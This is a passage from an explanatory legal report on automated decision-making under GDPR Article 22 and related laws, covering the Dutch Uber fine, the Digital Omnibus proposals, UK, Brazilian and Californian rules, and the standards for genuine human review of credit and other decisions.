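The largest penalty so far for automated decisions followed a 2020 complaint on behalf of Uber drivers in France. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed it with France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and eventually represented 171 drivers. The case moved to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaints had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

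On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a third fine, of €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers suspected of fraud lost access temporarily. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) gives the examples of drivers who seemed to have taken needless detours to raise the fare, or to have accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings led to temporary deactivation, and to permanent deactivation if they stayed low.

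The authority concluded that these decisions were automated because there was a "complete absence of human intervention", in the CNIL's words. They affected drivers significantly, since a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money from rides. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", according to PPC Land. She was asking for review before the decisions took effect, which would have spared an honest driver the loss of income.

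Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, but the authority says software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, an appeal would test this disagreement. Uber's records should show whether an employee opened each file before the account closed.

Uber has publicly defended its temporary suspensions for suspected fraud differently, saying that they were usually brief and that nobody permanently lost an account over suspected fraud without human review. Neither point contradicts the finding that software alone imposed the suspensions. A court may therefore have to decide how long someone must be without income before the effect is significant. An hour on a quiet morning might not be enough, but a week without fares could leave a driver unable to pay the rent. The driver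 also doesn't know at the start how long the suspension will last.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the years at issue and excludes the fraud suspensions, and the authority has not published its own total. The size of the fine is related more to the size of the company than to the number of drivers affected. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, less than half of the 4% maximum. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion.

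Uber also says, in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers can now appeal. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped, which may affect the size of the fine but does not make the earlier decisions lawful. The chance to appeal does not help Uber much here either, because a review on request comes after the automated decision and cannot turn it into a human one.

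Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared in October. Courts often reduce or overturn large fines of this kind, so the amount is less certain to stand than the regulators' view that cutting off a worker's income is a significant effect.

### Recommender systems

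Recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a platform shows to each user, make thousands of small choices about a person. These are harder to recognise than a loan refusal or a blocked account. In September 2026 Europe's regulators adopted the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), on how data protection law overlaps with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Board writes that "it cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content is a decision under Article 22(1), particularly when it can have serious consequences.

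This wording is cautious, and most recommendations would surely fail the third condition. People don't need protection from a suggested cooking video, but the case for protection is stronger when a job site shows well-paid vacancies to some users and hides them from others with the same qualifications. A user who never sees a vacancy is in much the same position as one whose application the software rejects, except that she has no refusal to complain about.

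Harm may also accumulate over many recommendations. A feed that shows a teenager little but extreme dieting videos for six months might affect her significantly, even though any one video probably would not. Article 22 refers to "a decision", and it is unclear whether six months of rankings can count as one. Human intervention would also be difficult, because the feed would change again before anyone finished reviewing it, whereas an employee can reconsider a refused loan in an afternoon. Changing the recommender system's settings would help this user more than having someone review her past recommendations.

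### The incentive to add a nominal human

A company may avoid all its Article 22 duties if an employee takes part in the decision, so the cheapest way to comply may be to have someone click "confirm".

The Austrian supplier's figures give an idea of how much staff time would be saved if Article 22 covers only adverse decisions. The supplier received up to 10,000 applications a month and said that people could not possibly assess the creditworthiness of every applicant. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time employees. If the supplier had to check only refusals, and refused one applicant in ten, checking those 1,000 refusals properly would take 250 hours a month, which is less than two full-time jobs. Glancing at each one for ten seconds would take under three hours, and the supplier could still truthfully say that a human had approved every refusal.

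Regulators say that a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement. This principle is right, but an applicant cannot tell whether the human check was meaningful or token, because she receives the same letter either way. A company that considers its decisions human-made is also unlikely to tell her that she could ask for a review.

On Davis and Schwemer's reading, a regulator should look for an earlier automated step and ask how much it affected the person, rather than whether the human's contribution was meaningful. The less the employee did, the more the result must be due to the software. This would make adding an employee less attractive, because even a conscientious one would not remove the score from the scope of Article 22. But to find out how much a score affected Marta, someone still has to answer the difficult question of whether the employee would have departed from it, and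 why.

The *SCHUFA* judgment adopts part of this approach, but how far the judgment extends is uncertain. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved and that neither company could or would explain the score to OQ. That part of the reasoning does not apply to a lender that calculates its own scores, because it holds all the information. The Court's concern about circumvention still applies, because an employee who almost always follows the lender's own score protects Marta no better than one who almost always follows SCHUFA's. Until a court extends the judgment to in-house scores, such a lender can argue that its employee made the only decision. HMRC took a similar position on its suspensions of child benefit.

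## When a machine may decide alone

If Article 22 covers the refusal of Marta's loan, the lender may let its software decide alone only when it can rely on a contract, a law or her explicit consent. Her protection therefore depends on how easily the lender can use one of these exceptions. The European Commission wants to widen the contract exception, and the United Kingdom has already dropped most of the restriction.

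### A prohibition or a right to object

Until the *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, lawyers disagreed about whether the lender needed an exception if the applicant had not objected. Those who thought the applicant had to object could point to the article's wording and its place among the rights of data subjects. They could also point to a directive on police data that the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR. Article 11 of that directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them. The GDPR is worded differently, which suggested that the legislators had not intended a prohibition there.

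The exceptions support the regulators' view that Article 22 is a prohibition. If a lender could automate refusals until somebody objected, it would have little reason to ask for explicit consent first. Recital 71 also lists when such decisions "should be allowed", which would be odd if companies could already make them in all other cases. Article 22 appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of data subjects, but this is weak evidence that people must invoke it, since the same chapter obliges controllers to tell people how their data is used without waiting for a request.

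The Court of Justice agreed with the regulators that the rule is a prohibition. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people in a year and 30 of them object. If people had to invoke the right, the lender would need an exception or a human decision only for those 30, and the other 970 refusals would be lawful even if no exception applied. Under a prohibition, the lender needs an exception for all 1,000. A regulator can act without a complaint, and any of the 970 can later claim compensation for harm.

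But once an exception applies, the 970 are no better off under a prohibition. Human intervention under Article 22(3) depends on a request, so nobody looks at their files again. How well a prohibition protects people who never complain therefore depends on how narrow the exceptions are.

### Necessity for a contract

The weak point of the contract exception is the word "necessary", which could apply to the decision or to its automation. A lender has to decide whether Marta is a good risk before it lends to her, but it does not have to leave that decision to software alone, because banks assessed borrowers long before they had computers. The exception covers nearly every loan, insurance policy and job application if only the decision must be necessary, but very few if the automation must be necessary too.

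Europe's regulators want the automation itself to be necessary. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a controller cannot rely on the exception if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But the guidelines accept that volume can make automation necessary. In their example, an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones.

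The Austrian electricity supplier could make the same argument, but if it turned down one applicant in ten, checking all its refusals would take fewer than two employees. It would then need automation only to avoid paying two salaries.

A company can also create the necessity through its own promises. A lender that promises an answer within 60 seconds cannot keep that promise with human staff. Regulators do not generally accept that a company can make data processing necessary just by writing it into its terms, and the same should apply to automated decisions. Still, some customers want an instant answer as part of the service they are buying.

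After *SCHUFA*, a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision, but Marta has no contract with the agency. The exception covers a contract between the person and "a data controller", which need not be the controller that made the decision. The agency might therefore rely on her contract with the lender, but it would have to show that its automated score was necessary for that contract.

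### Explicit consent

Consent has to be explicit and freely given. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not explicit enough. Suppose Marta cannot continue with her application form until she ticks a box agreeing to an automated decision. The GDPR's general rules on consent weigh heavily against a company that makes a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need.

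The consent exception therefore adds little. If automation is necessary for the loan, the lender can use the contract exception and does not need Marta's consent. Otherwise, the lender should not turn her away for withholding consent. Her consent is reliable only if she can refuse and still have her application considered, so someone at the lender must be ready to assess it by hand.

Even when people can choose a human decision, the alternatives may be unequal. A lender could offer an automated answer today or a human one in three weeks, and an applicant who needs a car for work would probably choose the faster one. Consent is not freely given if refusing it brings a disadvantage, but human decisions do take longer, and a court would have to decide how much delay is acceptable. Job applicants are in an even weaker position than loan applicants.

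Marta can withdraw her consent at any time, but this does not make earlier processing unlawful. If she withdraws it after the refusal arrives, that will not undo the decision, so she has to ask for a review.

### Authorisation by law

When a law authorises automated decisions, the state writes both the permission and the safeguards, which need not include human intervention. Sometimes the state writes these rules for its own decisions. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law may allow. Michigan's automated fraud findings show how much harm these decisions can do when the safeguards are poor.

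Some laws give people a right to human intervention where the GDPR does not require it. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide claims automatically if they grant the claim in full, or if they apply a binding scale of fees for medical treatment. If an insurer applying such a scale does not grant the claim in full, the patient can demand human intervention.

Germany and France set different limits on when public bodies may leave a decision entirely to a machine. Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Officials have discretion when they may choose between several lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment when courts largely accept their judgment, as when an examiner grades an oral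 exam. Software could therefore refuse a benefit because an income is above a fixed limit, if a law allowed it, but it could not choose between a warning and a fine.

The German rule can allow a machine to make some decisions that require judgment. Whether a trader is "reliable" enough to keep a business takes judgment, but the authority has no margin of assessment because courts fully review its answer. A decision that requires only arithmetic can also be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a way that left no room for discretion. The German requirement of a legal provision would have been better protection there than the exclusion of discretionary decisions, because the Australian government had no lawful basis for the debts.

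German authorities that automate decisions must also consider relevant facts that a person has stated but the automated procedure would miss. Under tax law, tax offices may assess returns automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at them, such as an entry by the taxpayer in a free-text field provided for this purpose. If Marta's lender had a similar field, she could have mentioned her new job contract there, and an employee would have read it before the lender sent the refusal.

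In 2018 France allowed public authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone under several conditions. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and it may not use sensitive data. If a person appeals to the authority, it may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The authority must also understand the system and any changes to it well enough to explain clearly and in detail how the system handled that person's case.

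The French Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld these rules in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It also concluded from the duty to explain that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval.

France therefore restricts the kind of software that may decide alone, whereas Germany restricts the kind of decision. The French limit excludes a system that keeps changing its criteria as it learns from new cases. It does not obviously exclude a model that learned from old cases and then stays fixed, since officials can approve each version before using it. But they may be unable to explain in detail why such a model refused a particular family, so the duty to explain may be a stricter limit than the ban on continued learning.

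### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, contains the governments' alternative.

| | Article 22 today | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
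|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | The person has "the right not to be subject to" such a decision | The decision "may be based solely on automated processing" but "only where" an exception applies | The person has the right "not to be subject to" such a decision, "unless" an exception applies |
| Contract exception | The decision must be "necessary" for the contract | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" | "Necessary", with the clarification in a recital |
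| Human intervention for decisions based on contract or consent | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |

The change to the basic rule matters less than it seems. Allowing companies to automate a decision "only where" an exception applies still prohibits them from doing so anywhere else. The Commission's wording even supports the *SCHUFA* reading more clearly than the present text, because it no longer suggests that the person has to exercise a right. But it also presents the rule as a permission for companies, so courts might read the exceptions more generously, and it removes the sentence that gives the right to the person.

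The addition to the contract exception would have a larger effect. It would settle the dispute over "necessary" in the lender's favour, since the lender could automate Marta's refusal even if a loan officer could have decided it just as well. Under the Commission's draft recital, a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the less intrusive one. This limit covers only the choice between programs, so the lender would not have to compare its program with a loan officer.

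The proposal also contained a drafting slip. Article 22(3), which guarantees human intervention, still referred to exceptions in the second paragraph, although the Commission had moved them to the first. Courts would surely have understood what the legislators meant, and the Council's May draft corrects the reference.

### For and against the change

According to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025), the package should make compliance cheaper while achieving the same objectives. The Commission's case also rests on certainty. An online lender cannot be sure today whether a regulator will accept that its automated refusals are necessary, so it may hire reviewers just to be safe, or not offer instant loans at all.

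The change might even help some applicants. If Marta's lender could automate openly under the contract exception, it would have less reason to involve an employee in name only. She could then demand human intervention without having to prove that no employee had a meaningful part in the refusal. Applicants would benefit only if lenders told them about the review and carried it out properly.

The digital rights network EDRi opposes the change and, in *The Digital Omnibus*, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's main safeguards against harmful automated decisions. If more companies can use the contract exception, more people will be protected only by a review they have to request, which does little for those who never answer an official letter. The clause would also replace the test that Europe's data protection authorities have applied for years, which rules out automation when a less intrusive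 method exists.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many decisions the change would affect. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026) records that the Commission submitted the package without an impact assessment and that many governments complained about this, especially for the GDPR provisions. Without an assessment, both the savings for lenders and the harm to applicants are uncertain.

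### Removed in February, back in April

The Council's first compromise draft, of 20 February 2026, deleted the Commission's changes to Article 22. In March, EDRi welcomed this and several other deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But on 17 April the Council presidency, then held by Cyprus, restored a milder version of the changes, and the Council of the EU attributed the new text to requests from several governments. The presidency had also considered the joint opinion on the whole package that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted in February.

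In the milder version, only Recital 38 clarifies that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Marta's lender would therefore get much of what the Commission offered, but not in the binding text.

Moving the clause may still affect how courts rule. Under the May draft, the exceptions apply if the "processing" is necessary for the contract, whereas today the "decision" has to be necessary. A judge who read the article literally might conclude that the automation itself must be necessary, which would contradict the recital. The Court of Justice does not let a recital override an article, so an applicant would have an argument that the Commission's version would have ruled out.

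Supporters of the reform dislike the Council's approach for a related reason. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the governments are cutting the binding text, lengthening the recitals and giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The Swedish business federation, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, says more generally that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Barczentewicz's complaint fits Article 22 well because regulators adopted the strict reading of "necessary" in their own guidelines, and under the Council's version they would be the first to decide how much weight to give the recital.

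Article 22 then seems to have dropped out of the dispute. When the presidency asked the governments' ambassadors for guidance in June, the open questions were about trade secrets, cookies and reporting cyber incidents. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October and accepted a revised text two weeks later. The late changes included stronger protection for trade secrets and a future Commission report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate. The negotiating mandate of 21 October, document 14756/26, therefore probably keeps the May draft's approach, with the prohibition in the article and the easier contract test in the recital.

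Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the German government had wanted, among other things, to have the effects assessed first.

The European Parliament has no position yet, but its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rijo reports that the privacy organisation noyb considered 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, harmful to privacy. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* scores each political group's amendments and places the Greens highest. Both assessments rest on campaigners' judgments about what weakens privacy and cover the whole package, so they are of little use for predicting what will happen to Article 22. In March the heads of state and government called for agreement on all such simplification packages before the end of 2026. This package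 will miss that deadline, because Parliament plans to settle its position only in February 2027.

### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as national law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A company no longer has to show that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It can generally use any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data, including its own legitimate interests if the person's interests do not outweigh them.

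The old kind of restriction still applies to sensitive data. A British lender that used payments to a clinic to judge Marta's health would still need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. It would not need to meet these conditions to let software decide based on her income and debts.

In return, the safeguards apply to all significant decisions that are solely automated. The controller must give people information about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. These safeguards cover decisions that a statute authorises, whereas the minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) of the EU's version do not. On paper, someone refused a benefit by a computer may therefore have a stronger right to human review in the UK than in an EU country whose legislators chose a different safeguard.

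The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and a minister can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The government could use this power to stop companies from adding a human in name only, or to accept fairly little involvement as enough. A person who never complains has less protection than before, because the company may automate the decision from the start and has to involve a human only if she asks.

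For loans, the Commission's Omnibus proposal would have produced much the same result, since nearly every lender could have used the contract exception. The two models differ more when no contract is being considered. In the UK, an organisation that blacklists people it has no dealings with could rely on its legitimate interests, but in the EU it would need their explicit consent or a law authorising the decision.

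### Brazil: a review, but not necessarily by a person

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profile. The 2018 text required a human to do the review. A provisional measure, a decree that takes effect before Congress votes on it, removed this requirement in December 2018. Congress tried to restore it the following year, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause and Congress did not override the veto.

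The president's reasons were commercial. In the official message, the president argued that mandatory human review would make the business models of many companies, particularly start-ups, unworkable and would affect credit risk analysis. The president also predicted that it would reduce consumer credit and even affect inflation and monetary policy.

A Brazilian lender may therefore let one program review another program's decision. This could be enough for Marta, who doesn't owe the debt, if the review begins by correcting the data. If the debt were hers, the review would help only if the second program could take her new job contract into account.

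Brazilian law gives the review some support by requiring the controller to provide clear information about the criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets. If the controller refuses in order to protect those secrets, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

### California: opting out, or appealing to a human

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Before using the software on someone, a business must notify them and generally offer a way to opt out.

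A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. It may therefore choose when a human becomes involved. The software never decides about people who opt out, but under an appeal system it decides about everyone, and a human reviews only the cases of people who object to the result.

Most businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs, because people who get what they wanted have no reason to appeal. An applicant may also prefer an appeal, since she does not know in advance whether the software will treat her badly. But a driver who loses an account while the appeal is pending, or a tenant who loses a flat to the next applicant, would have been better off opting out. Someone who ignores the notice does not get a human decision under either option.

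For some decisions, a Californian business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. For example, an employer may use software to assess applicants' ability to do a job without offering either, provided that the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This resembles Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision, since both protect people through the quality of the system rather than access to a person. A rejected applicant who suspects that the software does not work would have to find evidence herself or persuade the regulator to investigate.

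The Californian rules might not help Marta at all. They cover lending, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, and this exemption includes much of what a bank knows about a loan applicant.

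## What counts as a genuine human review

A human review is genuine if the reviewer examines the case and can reach a different result. The standard matters before a decision, because a genuine check takes the decision outside Article 22, and afterwards, when someone like Marta asks for a review.

The GDPR does not define either kind of review, so companies rely on guidance from regulators. The oldest guidance is WP251, the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on more detailed advice in March 2025. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on WP251, scientific literature, a few court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released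 whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the country's new rules in March 2026. It calls a check before the decision "human involvement" and a review afterwards "human intervention", but applies almost the same criteria to both. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In mid-November the ICO still described its guidance as forthcoming. None of these documents binds a court.

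### What the reviewer needs

Under the Working Party's guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the software's output without any influence on the result does not count. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, adds that the reviewer should have discretion. This matters because an employee can have the power to change a result but be told when to use it. A reviewer who may only correct factual errors could remove the other woman's debt from Marta's file but could not consider Marta's new job contract. The final Dutch guidance also covers this situation, since it requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert.

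The reviewer must also be competent, which for the ICO means having enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Marta's reviewer does not need to be able to program, but she should know that credit agencies sometimes confuse people with the same name. HMRC's temporary staff lacked this competence, since the department decided that checking payroll records was too difficult for them. The software's designers understand it, but their work does not count as involvement in Marta's case because they finished it long before she applied. Merely typing her details into the program does not count either.

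Access to data is probably the easiest requirement to underestimate. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says a reviewer should see all the relevant data and the original facts that the system used, and must consider any new evidence from the person. A reviewer who sees only "unpaid debts: 1" has no more information than the software had. To find out whether the debt is someone else's, she needs the agency's entry with the debtor's date of birth. Officials who reviewed Dutch childcare benefit claims had the opposite problem. They could read the family's file but did not know why the model had selected it.

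No regulator has set a minimum time for a review. The Working Party requires a "thorough assessment", which implies enough time to make one. Comparing two birth dates takes a minute, but working out a self-employed applicant's income may take an hour. A lender that expects each employee to complete 60 reviews an hour therefore leaves too little time to review some files properly.

The reviewer should also reach her own conclusion. In 2019 the ICO was already telling companies that reviewers must "weigh-up" and "interpret" a recommendation. None of the guidance requires the lender to bring in an outsider or to hide the score until the reviewer has read the file, although hiding it might make her less likely to defer to it.

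A reviewer's incentives can weaken her independence. If she approves a loan that the system refused and the borrower stops paying, the loss can be traced to her, but nobody will know if she refuses someone who would have repaid. Agreeing with a refusal is therefore safer for her career, even if her manager sincerely tells her to use her own judgment. A lender could reduce this problem by having a colleague re-examine some of the refusals she confirmed, as well as the loans she approved.

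Finally, the company should be able to show what the reviewer did. The Working Party wants controllers to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in the impact assessment they must carry out for risky uses of data. The ICO also wants a record of how the human reviewed each decision. The guidance does not specify the form of this record, but without reasons it would not show that the reviewer had considered the case.

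The Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) uses automated tools to select tax returns for checks, and the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined whether this complied with Article 22. According to the Belastingdienst, the regulator was concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to prove that it did. Failing to intervene is different from failing to prove intervention, but the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an unrecorded review may be of little use to the controller.

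In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) said that an organisation using such tools may let a risk selection significantly affect a person only after meaningful human intervention. The organisation must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals. These investigations cover problems that someone reviewing single files would miss, such as a model that selects foreign parents too often.

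### A proper review of Marta's refusal, and a sham one

Suppose Marta asks for a review in writing and encloses her proof that the debt is not hers. Her request goes to Ines, a credit officer who has the authority to approve a loan of this size herself. Ines reads the application, the factors behind the score, the credit agency's full entry and Marta's letter. The debtor in the agency's entry is eleven years older than Marta. Ines calls the creditor, who confirms that the debt belongs to someone else.

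Ines then sets the number of unpaid debts to zero and assesses the application from the beginning, including Marta's income and other commitments. Marta can afford the loan, so Ines approves it and writes two sentences explaining why she departed from the score. The review takes 25 minutes. It would have been just as genuine if Marta's income had been too low and Ines had refused the loan again.

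Suppose the request goes to Tom, who has the same job title and written authority. His screen shows the score, the refusal, and buttons to recalculate or confirm. Marta's documents are in a customer service mailbox that he cannot open. He recalculates the score, which stays the same because the record has not changed. He then confirms the refusal and chooses "score below threshold" from a list of reasons. Marta receives a letter stating that a member of staff has carefully reviewed her application.

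Tom's review fails because he never sees the debtor's date of birth or Marta's letter. Without that evidence, he can only check that the software applied its rule correctly, which it did. He has the authority to change the result but no information that would give him a reason to do so. The lender's records would still show a named employee with the right powers, a date and a reason.

Giving Tom access to the mailbox would fix the review for the mistaken debt, but perhaps not for a debt that really was Marta's. If his manual allows changes only when the data is wrong, he could read her new job contract, believe that it makes her a good risk, and still have to confirm the refusal. The review would fail because he lacks the authority to change the decision. A lender may have good reasons to give little weight to a contract signed last week, such as a probation period, but somebody has to be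 able to consider whether those reasons apply to her.

### Air passengers and the five in six wrong matches

The Court of Justice has discussed human review in most detail in two cases about passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold, such as names, itineraries, and payment and luggage details. Governments compare these records with police databases and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. The rulings interpret fundamental rights and the EU's rules on passenger data, not Article 22, so they do not bind Marta's lender directly.

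In Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, the Court assessed a draft agreement on sending passenger records to Canada and held that the EU could not conclude it in that form. The automated analysis relied on unverified data and general criteria, so it would always have some margin of error. The Court therefore required a person to re-examine every positive match individually, "by non-automated means", before the authorities took any measure against the passenger.

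The second case, C-817/19, concerned the EU's own directive on passenger data. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. In June 2022 the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. According to a European Commission working document that the Court cited, at least five out of six people whom the automated processing identified in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches.

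The reported figure is therefore correct, but it measures the share of matches that staff rejected on review. Staff would have cleared at least 500 of 600 people the system flagged. The true share of wrong matches was lower if reviewers rejected some correct matches, and higher if they accepted some wrong ones. The figure is close to the 85% in the earlier example of benefit claims, probably because the people the system looks for are rare here too.

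The Court concluded that the whole system was suitable for its purpose only if the human check worked properly. This went further than its 2017 position, which required a check because there was some margin of error. With five in six matches wrong, a reviewer who approved everything would expose five innocent travellers to questioning or worse for every correct match.

The Court also required member states to give reviewing staff clear rules and objective criteria for determining whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime and whether the processing discriminates. The staff must document their reviews. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result where relevant.

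The directive's criteria must be set in advance, so the Court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention and review. It was also concerned that if nobody can find out why a program produced a match, the reviewer cannot examine the reason for suspecting a particular passenger, and the individual review may become pointless. An opaque credit score creates a similar but milder difficulty for Ines. She can still use payslips and bank records to judge whether Marta will repay, whereas an officer with an unexplained match may not know what to look for.

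Objective criteria restrict a reviewer's discretion. The Court wanted criteria partly so that officers would treat similar passengers alike, but if the criteria prescribe the outcome of every case, the officer just applies rules as the software does, only more slowly. A workable compromise is to prescribe what the reviewer must check and let her decide what follows from it. For Marta's lender, a rule could require every reviewer to compare birth dates and read the applicant's letter without specifying how much weight to give a new job.

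### Human review under other EU laws

Other EU laws require human involvement at different times, and some demand much more of the human than others.

| Rule | When a human acts | What the human must do | Does the person have to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | After the decision | Re-examine it, with power to change it | Yes |
| Passenger data rulings | Before any measure against the passenger | Check each match individually | No |
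| AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Monitor the system and be able to override or stop it | No |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Before anyone acts on a match | Two people separately verify and confirm it | No |
| Platform Work Directive, account suspensions | When the platform decides | Make the decision | No |
| Platform Work Directive, review | After the decision, with a reply within two weeks | Reconsider it and reply in writing | Yes |
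| Digital Services Act, complaints | After a moderation decision | Supervise the answer, which software may not decide alone | Yes |

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include software for assessing creditworthiness and for selecting job applicants. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats Article 14 as clarifying what human involvement means.

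The duty in Article 14 is broader than the right in Article 22, but it may do less for an individual. Marta's lender could appoint a qualified employee who watches the refusal rate, investigates sudden changes and can switch the software off. This might satisfy the duty without anybody reading Marta's file. But that employee has a better chance than Ines of noticing that the software refuses too many people with common surnames.

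Article 14 is also unusual in naming automation bias. A system's design must enable the people overseeing it to remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much. The 1992 memorandum on the Data Protection Directive had already raised this concern, and the AI Act now turns it into a design requirement. People who are aware of a bias may still not overcome it, and experiments can test whether warnings and training help.

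The strictest rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A waiver would remove the safeguard in some of the settings where a wrong match can do the most harm.

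The word "separately" matters. Suppose 100 matches are wrong and each reviewer mistakenly confirms 20% of wrong matches. If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, only about four wrong matches get through. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match and simply agrees, 20 get through, as with one reviewer. Requiring two confirmations also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, one reviewer rejects ten out of 100, and two independent reviewers reject 19 between them.

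The AI Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists, including credit scoring, don't help Marta yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, European lenders and employers mainly have to follow the GDPR.

The Platform Work Directive is stricter than the GDPR for people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, including the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a human acts before the worker loses any income. The directive makes no exceptions for contract or consent, so a platform could not defend automatic suspensions like those Uber was fined for by arguing that they were necessary.

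Workers can also demand an explanation and a review of decisions that an automated system made or supported. The platform must reply in writing, with precise reasons, within two weeks, whereas the GDPR allows a month and sometimes three. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible. A suspended driver could still lose two weeks of fares while waiting for the reply.

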